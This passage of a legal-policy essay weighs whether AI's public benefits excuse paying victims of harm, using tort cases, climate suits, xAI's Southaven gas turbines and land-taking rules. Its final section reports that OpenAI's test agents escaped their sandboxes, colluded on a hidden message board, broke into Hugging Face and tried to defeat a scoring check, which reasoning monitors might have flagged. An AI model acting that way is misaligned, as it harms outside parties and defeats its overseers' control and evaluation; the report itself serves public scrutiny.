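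Three hypothetical kilns show how the test works. In each case, the smoke costs one neighbour 30, and the gain is spread over many buyers.

| Kiln | Owner's gain | Buyers' gain | Neighbour's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable kiln | 40 | 60 | −30 | 70 |
| Wasteful kiln | 12 | 8 | −30 | −10 |
| Cheap-brick kiln | 20 | 80 | −30 | 70 |

The profitable kiln passes the test because its owner can pay the neighbour 30 and keep 10 while the buyers keep their 60, so nobody is worse off than before he lit it. If he pays nothing, the total net gain is still 70, but the neighbour loses 30. Even if she is one of the sixty buyers, who each gain 1 from the bricks, she still loses 29 overall.

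The wasteful kiln does more harm than good, but its owner will still run it if he does not have to pay for the harm, since he makes 12. If he has to pay 30, he will stop. So a duty to pay also helps to show whether an activity benefits the public, because an owner who never has to pay has little reason to find out.

Bramwell argued that public benefit does not show that the victim should go unpaid. If an activity's gains are larger than its losses, there is money to pay the victim, and if they are smaller, the activity does not benefit the public.

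The cheap-brick kiln is a harder case. It does the public as much good as the profitable one, but most of the gain goes to buyers, who pay much less for the bricks than they are worth to them. The owner makes only 20, so to pay for harm of 30 he has to collect at least another 10 from his buyers, who would gladly pay it rather than lose their bricks. If he can't raise his prices, perhaps because a rival kiln in an empty valley has no neighbours to compensate, he will close and the public will lose the net gain of 70. An AI developer that kept only 3% of the social value it created, the share Nordhaus found for past innovators, would face a more extreme version of this problem. With total gains of 100 and harm of 30, it would have to collect another 27 from its users.

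Bramwell's test also leaves out the cost of making people pay. Suppose that settling the profitable kiln's debt of 30 cost 80 in lawyers, experts and court time. The total would then fall from 70 to −10, and everyone together would have been better off if the neighbour had put up with the smoke. This is a fair objection to lawsuits over small losses, but a much weaker one where the losses are large, or where somebody can collect and pay out the money cheaply, as some countries have tried to do with compensation funds.

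Economists adopted the first half of Bramwell's reasoning but often leave out the second. They call a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement (after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed tests of this kind in 1939) if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. Without payment, the profitable kiln is only a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, and with payment it is both. The public-benefit objection treats a Kaldor–Hicks improvement as if it were a Pareto improvement. If AI's total benefits exceed its total harms, the winners could compensate the losers, but the people harmed would have nothing to complain of only if the winners had paid.

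### What the general good was supposed to buy

Earl is better read as counting what Losee gained from industry as a whole, since one paper mill is unlikely to have brought him enough to rebuild his property. Over a lifetime, a man in New York in 1873 probably gained more from railways, canals and factories together than he could expect to lose from an exploding boiler. If everyone would be better off in a society with industry and no strict liability than in one without industry, then everyone has a reason to accept the first, including the unlucky few whose buildings a boiler will one day hit.

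There was a third option, which was to have industry and make its owners pay for the harm it caused. Earl himself discussed an example, the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher*. Water from a new reservoir had broken through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The courts made the reservoir's owner pay although he had not been careless himself, and the House of Lords confirmed that decision in 1868. Earl answered that American law was different. But England kept its reservoirs and factories, and an English mine owner was paid for his flooded mine and still shared in the general good of industry.

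A benefit that people would receive either way can't be what they get in exchange for their loss. Losee would still have had his railways if Buchanan and Bullard had paid him. Similarly, a person who uses a free chatbot will go on using it whether or not the developer pays for the damage to the clinic's booking system, unless such payments are large enough to make the developer raise prices or withdraw products. How far liability would do that is a question of fact. But only the benefits that would disappear under liability can count as what victims get in exchange, and these must be smaller than the benefits of AI as a whole.

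### A neighbour with his own boiler

Earl's second kind of compensation, the neighbour's right to run the same machinery, supports his conclusion better. Suppose that two neighbours each run a boiler, and that each boiler has a 1 in 100 chance every year of doing $10,000 of damage next door. If neither can claim from the other, each loses $100 a year on average. If each must pay for the damage his own boiler does, each still loses $100 a year on average, because he recovers his own losses but pays for his neighbour's, and there are legal fees on top.

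Bramwell also accepted that neighbours must put up with the small annoyances of ordinary life on each other's land, because each of them causes the same annoyances in turn. He called this a rule of "give and take, live and let live". But Bramwell's neighbours actually do to each other what they complain of, and the annoyances are trifling, whereas Earl required only that Losee have the *right* to install a boiler. In the example above, a neighbour who has that right but doesn't run a boiler imposes no risk and bears $100 a year of it, and the right is worth very little to him if he has no straw to boil.

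A century later, the law professor Fletcher gave the best-known account of reciprocal risk in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He distinguished two ways of deciding who should bear a loss. Under what he called the paradigm of reasonableness, a court considers whether the risk does society more good than harm, and if it does, the victim gets nothing. Under the paradigm of reciprocity, the court ignores the social value of the activity and compares the risks the two parties impose on each other. Earl's appeal to the general good fits the first paradigm, and his appeal to the neighbour's own boiler fits the second.

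Fletcher defended reciprocity, the principle that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security from risk. People must bear without compensation the background risks that they all impose on one another, but they can claim for an injury that results from a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one that is greater in degree and different in kind from the risks they impose in return. Two aircraft flying near each other create the same risk of collision, so one owner can claim from the other only for careless flying or poor maintenance. A house poses no danger to the aircraft above it, so the householder can claim for a crash without proving carelessness. Most people have pets or children who sometimes damage a neighbour's property, but few keep wild animals, so the keeper of a wild animal must pay for any harm it does.

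The setting therefore matters a great deal. Fletcher suggested that *Rylands* would have gone the other way in textile country, where mills and reservoirs were common, because each owner would have threatened the others with flooding, whereas the mine owner in the actual case threatened nobody with it. By the same reasoning, whether Losee deserved to lose depends on whether he or his neighbours also ran boilers, and Earl did not ask about that.

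Even someone who creates a nonreciprocal risk is not always liable for it. Fletcher allowed two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. In one case he discussed, a company's blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young, and the company was not held liable because it could not have anticipated this. An AI developer might plead ignorance when a model does something nobody foresaw. But Fletcher noted that people who blast rock or dust crops usually know the characteristic risks of what they do. The same goes for companies that publish long lists of the ways their models might cause harm, so ignorance is a poor excuse for a known risk such as phishing emails.

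### Do AI developers and the public endanger each other?

The answer depends on which part of the public we mean. Neither the clinic whose booking system an AI agent damaged nor the strangers in Weil's example who received phishing emails put the developer at comparable risk. They are like the householder under the flight path. Like Losee, they have a formal right to do the same, since the law in most places lets anyone train a large model. But competing with Anthropic takes many billions of dollars, so that right is worth less to a small clinic than the right to install a boiler was to Losee.

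A defender of the developers could reply that the comparison should cover more than AI, because everyone who uses the internet puts others at some risk. Someone who never updates a home router may let criminals use it to attack other people's computers, including a developer's. Fletcher admitted that his theory has no precise rule for which risks are of the same kind. The risks from keeping dogs and cats presumably offset each other, but he was unsure about a car and a bicycle, or about baseball in the street and hunting in the woods. He was also unsure whether a risk counts as mutual only if everybody takes part, or whether half the community is enough.

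For AI developers, though, the difference in scale is so large that the risks are unequal under almost any choice of category. If one neighbour runs a hundred boilers and the other runs one, the first causes the other an average of $10,000 in damage a year and suffers $100. A person with a neglected router endangers a few others by accident, while a developer may deploy one flawed model to hundreds of millions of people at once.

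The reciprocity argument is stronger between users. If nearly everyone had an AI agent that sends messages and makes purchases, each user would expose the others to their agent's mistakes and accept the same risk in return, much as drivers do. Fletcher's theory would then let one user claim compensation from another only for carelessness. But many people still use no AI and, like pedestrians among drivers, bear the risk without imposing it. Users also create different amounts of risk. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes usually creates far less than a business that lets an agent run its accounts.

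The risks that drivers share do not excuse the manufacturer of a defective car. Fletcher discusses a 1969 California case, *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.*, which extended car makers' strict liability to bystanders hurt by a defect in somebody else's car. He saw the issue as whether motorists as a group should pay more for their cars so that makers could cover the cost of injuries to outsiders. The court stressed that bystanders cannot protect themselves against a defective car. An AI developer that sells access to a model resembles a car maker, or the Clutes, more than a driver. At Losee's first trial, the judge dismissed his claim against the Clutes. Yet testimony in the companion case, the New York Court of Appeals' *Losee v. Clute* (1873), tended to show that they had built the boiler badly and of poor iron.

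Not everyone accepts that reciprocity matters. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues that it has no convincing moral rationale, and that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the risky activity are distributed. There is something to this. Imagine a village with one fire engine, whose volunteers now and then knock down a gatepost on the way to a fire. The villagers pose no such danger to the volunteers, so the risk is nonreciprocal, but it would be hard to make the volunteers pay out of their own pockets for a service that protects every house equally and earns them nothing. (The village might well pay for the gatepost.)

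Slavny's second consideration supports the public-benefit objection better than Fletcher does, because it makes the distribution of benefits relevant to who owes what. But it does not help developers much in practice. They are not volunteers, and the benefits of AI are spread far less evenly, among users as well as owners, than the protection of a village fire engine. On the first consideration, a developer can usually do much more to prevent an agent from stealing identities than the victims can.

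### Oil, and the people who burned it

In September 2017 the cities of Oakland and San Francisco sued five oil companies, including BP, Chevron and Exxon Mobil. They wanted the companies to pay billions of dollars into a fund for sea walls and other defences against rising seas. The cities alleged that the companies had long known the danger of selling fossil fuels and had played it down in advertising. They also alleged that fuels the five had produced accounted for more than 11% of all the carbon dioxide and methane pollution that had built up since the Industrial Revolution.

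In June 2018, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaints*, 2018). He accepted the science, as the companies did. The cities had sued for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. To decide whether an interference is unreasonable, courts usually weigh the harm against the usefulness of the activity. On usefulness, Alsup wrote that oil and coal had fuelled the industrial revolution and the modern world, and that everyone had benefited. He then asked whether it would be fair to ignore "our own responsibility in the use of fossil fuels" and blame the suppliers.

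Alsup wrote that he recognised these questions but did not resolve them, though people sometimes cite this passage as if it had decided the case. He dismissed the suit because earlier decisions held that the Clean Air Act had displaced judge-made federal law on domestic greenhouse gas emissions. He also thought that emissions abroad were a matter for Congress and diplomats, and that a California jury should not set energy policy for the world.

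The cities' answer to the point about usefulness was close to Bramwell's. They relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which distinguishes an order to stop an activity from an order to pay for its harm. Under the Restatement, it may be reasonable to continue an important activity if one pays for the damage, "but unreasonable to continue it without paying". On this view, the usefulness of oil is a reason not to ban it, but does not settle the question of payment. Alsup replied that this judgment, too, belonged to Congress or to diplomacy.

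He also relied on an exception in the Restatement. A court may order payment for serious harm without weighing the usefulness of the activity, unless having to pay for this and similar harm would make the activity unfeasible. Alsup thought the suits taken together would almost certainly make the companies' fossil fuel production unfeasible. That may be right, but he gave no figures, and it seems inconsistent with a footnote in the same order. He explained there that the cities did not need money in advance for walls they had not yet built, because the companies would still be in business and "good for any liability" when the bills arrived.

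Suppose the suits really would have ended oil production. Under Bramwell's test, there are two possible explanations. One is that oil does more harm than good, as with the wasteful kiln, in which case the plea that everyone benefits has no basis. The other is that oil does more good than harm, as with the cheap-brick kiln, but the benefits go mostly to the people who use it, and the companies could not collect enough from them. Fletcher had considered this second possibility in a footnote. He wrote that if paying compensation would have undesirable economic effects on the defendant, the just solution is to subsidise the defendant or set up a public compensation scheme, not to leave the victim unpaid.

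### The suits in late 2026

The Ninth Circuit set aside Alsup's judgment in *City of Oakland v. BP PLC* (2020). It held that the cities' original claim arose under California law and that Alsup's reasons for keeping it in federal court were wrong. It told him to consider whether the federal court had jurisdiction on some other basis. Legal Planet's *Ninth Circuit Hands California Local Governments Big Climate Change Win* (2020) stresses that the ruling was procedural, so the appeal court neither endorsed nor rejected what he had written about fairness. The Climate Litigation Database's *City of Oakland v. BP p.l.c* records that in October 2022 the federal court granted the cities' renewed motion to return to state court.

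The most important current case comes from Colorado, where the city and county of Boulder sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor in 2018 over the effects of climate change. The US Supreme Court heard argument on 5 October 2026 about whether the suit can go ahead. Its ruling could determine what happens to more than two dozen similar claims (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The Trump administration urged the court to end the suit (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case as Trump administration urges court to kill it*). At the hearing, some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*), but Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome open. No ruling had appeared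 by early December.

The companies may well win. If they win on constitutional grounds, American courts will have decided that states can't use their own law to make oil companies pay for climate damage, without deciding whether a share in the benefits of oil counts as payment for that damage.

### "You were repaid" and "you helped"

Alsup's question about fairness contains two arguments that need separate answers. The first, which is Earl's argument about the general good, is that the people of Oakland have benefited so much from oil that they have no complaint about its harms. The second is that they burned the oil themselves, so they are partly responsible for those harms. The two arguments are easy to confuse because most people who benefit from oil also burn it, but in other cases only one of them applies.

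A patient benefits from AI if her hospital uses it to read scans. If an AI agent working for an unrelated business then steals her identity, one could argue that her better medical care should be set against her loss, but she did not help to cause the theft. A shopkeeper, by contrast, might tell an agent to obtain stock by any means it can find. If the agent breaks into a supplier's computers and the deal falls through, leaving the shopkeeper with a loss, he is still partly to blame for the break-in even though he gained nothing from AI.

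The two arguments also reduce what the developer owes by different amounts. Set-off could at most reduce the patient's compensation by the value of her better care (and perhaps not even that, as courts restrict such deductions when land is at stake). The shopkeeper's case requires dividing responsibility. If the supplier lost 30 and a court finds the developer 60% responsible and the shopkeeper 40%, the developer owes 18 and the shopkeeper owes 12. The supplier still receives the full 30 if both can pay. Only a victim who helped cause the harm should receive less on this ground.

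The responsibility of oil's users is a serious argument, but it supports a smaller payment rather than none. Oakland had roughly 430,000 people in 2018, in a world of about 7.6 billion. Even if each of them had caused four times the average emissions, the city's residents would have been responsible for about 0.02% of the total, which is too little to justify denying the city any payment. Other users of oil are responsible for far more, but they are not the claimants. If a court divided responsibility for each tonne of carbon dioxide equally between the company that sold the fuel and the person who burned it, the five companies would answer for about 5.5% of the harm instead of 11%.

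An equal division might also be too lenient on the companies. People who use a product are less responsible for its harms if its makers misled them about the danger, and according to Kusnetz, the pending cases accuse the oil companies of doing this. In Alsup's court, the cities' lawyers had treated the alleged deception as only a "plus factor" and based their claim on ordinary sales by companies that knew the risk. That made it much easier to ask why the sellers should be responsible for what the buyers did.

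The users' responsibility is a weaker defence for AI developers than for oil companies. Almost everyone who might sue over climate change has burned oil or bought goods that depended on it, whereas many of the people AI puts at risk do not use it. Oil also does nothing to the climate until someone burns it, which is what its buyers intend to do, but an AI agent can do things its user neither asked for nor expected, like the phishing in Weil's example. A developer has a better case when a user deliberately uses a model to commit a crime or ignores a clear warning. That user should then bear much of the cost, but the millions who asked for help with spreadsheets did nothing to cause the harm, and the benefit they got does not make the victim any more responsible for it.

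## Gas turbines in Memphis: the neighbours of an AI data centre

An AI data centre can harm its neighbours much as Turnley's brick kilns harmed Bamford. Elon Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX bought in early 2026 and made part of a division called SpaceXAI, has built data centres for its chatbot Grok in Memphis, Tennessee. The grid could not deliver enough electricity in time, so the company generated its own with gas turbines, first in Memphis and then in Southaven, just over the state line in Mississippi. People all over the world can use Grok, but only those who live near the turbines breathe the exhaust and hear the noise. Critics of the public-benefit objection have such cases in mind when they reply that AI's benefits are uneven and its burdens concentrated.

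### Turbines first, permits later

The first data centre, Colossus 1, stands beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood of Memphis. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to begin a lawsuit over the Southaven site, 16 turbines powered Colossus 1 by August 2024. The company had started them without having applied for an air permit. By the end of March 2025 it had installed 35 turbines, with a total capacity of 421 megawatts.

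In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department approved 15 permanent turbines for the site, the Tri-State Defender reported. They had to use selective catalytic reduction, which converts most of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. The permit caps these oxides, a main cause of smog, at 87 tons a year. The company told the Memphis Flyer that the facility would be the "lowest emitting of its kind in the country". Opponents appealed, but the county's board upheld the permit with one vote against. According to the department, the federal Environmental Protection Agency had told it that temporary turbines needed no permit.

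Meanwhile, the company had made plans to install turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, for a second data centre, Colossus 2, about a mile away in Memphis. It told Mississippi's environmental regulator in July 2025, and the regulator replied four days later that the turbines would be exempt from permits. They counted as "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and as "temporary" because each would leave within twelve months.

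Southaven had 27 turbines by December 2025 and 33 by April 2026. In July, state regulators counted 69, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged, as Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. Together they could generate about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes.

### What the turbines could emit

In the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), an engineer estimated that the 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the 33 turbines 2,508 tons. The next largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in the most recent reporting year. According to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), the estimate for Southaven had risen by October to more than 5,000 tons, along with over 400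 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Earthjustice is one of the groups representing the NAACP, so all these figures come from one side of the case. The turbine estimates are also maximums, and turbines that stand idle for part of the year emit less. The 743 tons are actual emissions, so the comparison may overstate the gap.

The permit for the permanent plant in Southaven gives a better idea of how much pollution was avoidable. It allows 41 turbines with a capacity of 1,200 megawatts to emit 423 tons a year, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. The 27 temporary turbines could emit 1,733 tons a year from 495 megawatts, or 3.5 tons per megawatt, ten times as much. Of the 33 turbines on site in April, only the 14 smallest had catalytic controls. The company's consultants told the regulator that the larger ones used water injection, a weaker method.

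The two sides also disagree about how bad the air is. DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, officially meets federal air standards, and the regulator could permit the permanent plant only if the company's modelling showed that the plant would not push pollution above those standards. The NAACP answers that monitors in DeSoto County and Memphis have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years. It adds that the company's model of the permanent plant predicted pollution above "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometres from the stacks. Those levels are screening thresholds, so exceeding them does not prove that the air is unsafe. But a federal court has found that no level of fine particles is safe and that any increase in exposure slightly raises the risk of death.

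High-ozone days in DeSoto County have been increasing since 2019, well before the turbines arrived, and Memphis already had high rates of emergency visits and deaths from asthma. This makes it hard for any one person to prove that a turbine caused an illness. A child who has an asthma attack in Southaven might have had it without the turbines. Under the Risk Compensation Principle, the child's family could instead claim for exposure to risk, and would only have to show that the child breathed the exhaust.

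### The people next door

The plant is half a mile from the nearest homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Nine schools and at least ten congregations lie within three miles. About 39% of Southaven's residents are Black. Across the state line in Tennessee, about 94% of the residents within five miles are Black, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. They cannot vote in Mississippi, whose regulator granted the exemption.

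Gaffney visited Taylor Logsdon, who bought a house near the site for $79,000 about eleven years ago. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper. The company has built a $7 million sound wall, but the couple's children say the noise still keeps them awake, and Logsdon doubts the family could afford to move. An NAACP member, a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines, wears earplugs at night.

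None of these people agreed to live beside a power plant. A permit application would have given them a chance to comment before the company built it, so the exemption deprived them of a hearing as well as the pollution controls. The permanent plant did have a public hearing, in February 2026, but a hearing does not require residents' consent, and those who objected still got the plant.

### The lawsuits and who would be paid

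The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce pollution rules in court. It wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits and proper controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models capable of supporting national-security work.

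The court rejected the department's request on 19 October. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the department can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused the company's own motion to dismiss (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The company said it had relied on the exemption from Mississippi's regulator, but Brown held that the regulator's view did not bind the court and that the plant was not a mobile source under federal rules. The regulator replied that her order does not bind it either, because it is not a party to the case (Rozier, 2026, *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*). The possible fines in that title are for starting construction without permits to control polluted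 rainwater.

The company's reliance on the regulator matters in deciding how severely to punish it, but much less under the benefit-burden principle, which does not depend on fault.

In July the company agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*), and at the end of August it said it had shut down 11 (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). But after a two-day hearing in November, the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The neighbours will probably live beside a large gas plant for years, though it will be much cleaner if it performs as its permit requires.

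Even if the NAACP wins everything it has asked for, its members will receive almost no money. Penalties in these suits go to the US Treasury, apart from up to $100,000 that a judge may direct to environmental projects. Residents filed a separate suit, the one most like Bamford's, over the noise, which they blame for lower home values and a worse quality of life. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* describes it as a proposed class action, in which a few residents want to sue on behalf of all those affected.

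The Justice Department's national-security argument is a version of the public-benefit objection. It is a reasonable argument against switching the turbines off, but a weak one against paying the neighbours. If the whole country needs Colossus 2, then by Bramwell's test the country can afford to compensate the people who live next to it. The Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, so taxpayers could bear some of the cost of compensation through the price of Grok.

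### What Southaven gets

Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, told the court that the company's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, gives a figure of only 100 jobs for a development of six data centres. Reeves may have been counting construction workers and suppliers, which would explain much of the difference.

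Southaven has about 55,000 residents, so the company's $20 billion in spending comes to roughly $364,000 per resident, but much of the money in any AI data centre goes on chips made elsewhere. One hundred jobs is one for every 550 residents. If each job paid $100,000 a year and local people filled all of them, the wages would average about $180 per resident, with nearly all of the money going to 100 households.

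Taxes could spread the gains more evenly, but Mississippi has offered data centres large tax incentives, some lasting decades, and Harress reports that details of the deals remain hidden from the public. Without those details, outsiders cannot work out what each resident gains. The promise about electricity rates is also uncertain. In neighbouring Louisiana, the utility Entergy had assured customers that Meta would cover the cost of powering its large data centre there, but in October it acknowledged that customers could pay part of a bill of roughly $20 billion. Entergy still expects the project to save them $4 billion over two decades, but does not guarantee it.

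Averages are even less useful for describing the burdens. Five thousand tons of nitrogen oxides, divided among the roughly one million people in the Memphis area, would come to about 10 pounds each, but the nurse with the earplugs is exposed to far more than someone thirty miles upwind. She is also no more likely than that person to get one of the 100 jobs.

The company gained time by doing without controls. It applied for the permanent plant's permit on 22 August 2025 and received it 201 days later, on 11 March 2026. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 495 megawatts would bring in about $2.7 billion to $3.3 billion in 201 days. The maximum penalty for a single violation over the same period is $25 million, less than 1% of that revenue, though a court could find several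 violations.

These figures are rough, and revenue is not profit, but they show that the benefit at stake was a head start, which was worth most to the company. Without it, Grok's users would still have had their chatbot, perhaps in a weaker version for some months, and could have used a competitor's in the meantime.

Mississippi Today reported in October that SpaceXAI had offered to buy homes near its Southaven data centres. A fair offer would help those owners more than any share in the general benefits of AI, but it would not help tenants.

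### When the state takes a strip of a farm

American courts have long had to decide which benefits count against a loss, because governments often take part of someone's land for a road or a railway. The owner is entitled to compensation for the land taken and for any damage to the rest. But the project may also make the remaining land more valuable, and the government would like to deduct that increase from the compensation.

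Many state courts divide such benefits into two kinds. A *special* benefit goes to this owner's land in particular, such as a corner position on the new road. A *general* benefit goes to the whole neighbourhood, such as easier travel to town. The government may set off the special benefit against what it owes, but must ignore the general one. (Some states also restrict what even a special benefit can reduce.)

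Suppose the state takes a strip of a farm to build a road. The farmer loses $30,000, including damage to the remaining fields. The road raises the value of those fields by $18,000, as it does for similar farms throughout the valley. It also gives this farm the only good site for a petrol station, worth another $8,000. The table compares the farmer with a neighbour who lost no land.

| Rule | State pays the farmer | Farmer's overall gain | Neighbour's gain |
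|---|---|---|---|
| No set-off | $30,000 | $26,000 | $18,000 |
| Set off special benefits only | $22,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Set off all benefits | $4,000 | $0 | $18,000 |

The rule exists to produce the result in the second row, where both farmers share in the general benefit and the one who lost land ends up exactly as well off as the one who didn't. In the third row, the farmer whose land the state took has in effect paid $18,000 for a benefit that the neighbour gets free.

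New Jersey's highest court rejected the distinction in *Borough of Harvey Cedars v. Karan* (2013). The beach town had taken the right to build a 22-foot dune on more than a quarter of Harvey and Phyllis Karan's seafront property. The dune blocked their view of the ocean but protected their house from storms. Because the dune shielded the whole town, the trial judge treated the protection as a general benefit and did not let the jury hear about it. The jury awarded the Karans $375,000.

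The Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial, and the Karans later settled for $1. The court thought the labels "general" and "special" confused juries, and that the proper measure was the change in the property's market value. If a buyer would pay more for a house behind a dune, that increase counts, even if every other house on the street has gained value too. Speculative benefits, and those nobody can reasonably calculate, still do not count.

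A good argument for the New Jersey rule is that the Karans' house was at serious risk from the sea, so paying them for the view while ignoring the protection would have left them better off than selling at a fair price. But the rule does not solve the problem in the table's third row, because neighbours further inland got the protection without giving up any land.

### Which benefits the turbines' neighbours would have to deduct

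These rules are only an analogy, because they set what a government owes when it takes land, and SpaceXAI is a private company that took no land from the Logsdons or the nurse. The Clean Air Act and nuisance law govern the neighbours' claims.

Access to Grok would be a general benefit, so courts that follow the traditional rule would ignore it. Courts that follow the New Jersey rule would ignore it too, because it does not raise the price of the Logsdons' house, however large the gain to users may be. A buyer may pay more for a house behind a dune, but nobody pays more for a house in Southaven because its owner can use a chatbot, since people can use the same chatbot in Seattle.

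The two rules differ over benefits that the whole town shares. Suppose that noise from the turbines takes $20,000 off the value of a house, while taxes from the data centres pay for better schools, which add $5,000 to every house in Southaven. The owner would receive the full $20,000 under the traditional rule, but $15,000 under the New Jersey rule. A family across town, with the same schools and no noise, would keep its $5,000. So even under the New Jersey rule, a developer could get at most a discount for improvements to the town, and it would have to show that they had raised the value of the house.

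Nuisance law has its own rule on set-off, which is stricter than New Jersey's. Under the Restatement of Torts, a wrongdoer can deduct from damages only a special benefit to the same interest that it harmed. Better schools or access to a chatbot would not offset a child's lost sleep.

A developer also has a weaker case for a deduction than the borough had. When Harvey Cedars pays less for a dune, the saving goes to the public that needed the dune, including the Karans as local taxpayers. SpaceXAI's shareholders would keep the saving from paying its neighbours less, unless the company chose to pass it on.

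## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: harm to a company outside the test

Hugging Face benefits from AI far more than the people who live beside the Southaven turbines, who get little from it except access to a chatbot. The company runs a platform where developers share models and training data, so it would have far less business if AI were not so useful. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. If benefiting from AI can ever compensate a victim in advance, it should do so in this case.

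### How a security test reached another company

OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. It gave them a set of very hard tasks called ExploitGym inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and left out many of the protections it gives its customers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work alone. Some guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

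Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, and the safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any task in the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI's scoring system did not include the check they were trying to get past, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

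Some of the facts suggest carelessness. In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen one agent using a message board and others getting onto the internet. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In its defence, OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents combined flaws nobody knew about.

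If OpenAI was careless, Hugging Face could bring an ordinary negligence claim without relying on the benefit-burden principle. Hugging Face's gains from AI could still reduce its damages, because a court can apply set-off to a negligence claim too.

### What Hugging Face lost and what OpenAI offered

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The company reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI later said that the agents had obtained "limited private data" and had copied some private test material into a public dataset. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI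 gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed.

The clean-up was probably a large part of the cost. Hugging Face closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models refused because the requests contained real attack code. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on the company's own computers.

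The disclosure did not estimate the cost of any of this. It also advised the platform's users to replace their access tokens (the codes that let their programs log in). If 100,000 users had each spent ten minutes doing so, they would have lost nearly 17,000 hours in total, though no single user would have lost enough to justify a lawsuit.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. It joined the investigation and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that lets security teams use its models' hacking skills for defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he also asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power, so that the Hugging Face community could build defences against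 such attacks. That sum is a little less than one day's revenue for OpenAI at its third-quarter rate. When the article appeared, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. In September the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter that OpenAI had still not released the logs the congressman had asked for.

Delangue's $100 million in computing power would help a large group of people who may face the next such attack. That makes it closer to payment for exposure to risk than to damages, and the figure is not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. The Next Web argues that what OpenAI owes depends on the cause. If the agents escaped on their own, the whole field has a new problem, but if an engineer set up the test badly, OpenAI "owes an apology rather than a fund". That may be right about the fund, but an engineer's mistake would strengthen Hugging Face's claim for its own clean-up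 costs, which an apology would not cover.

### California's lawsuit

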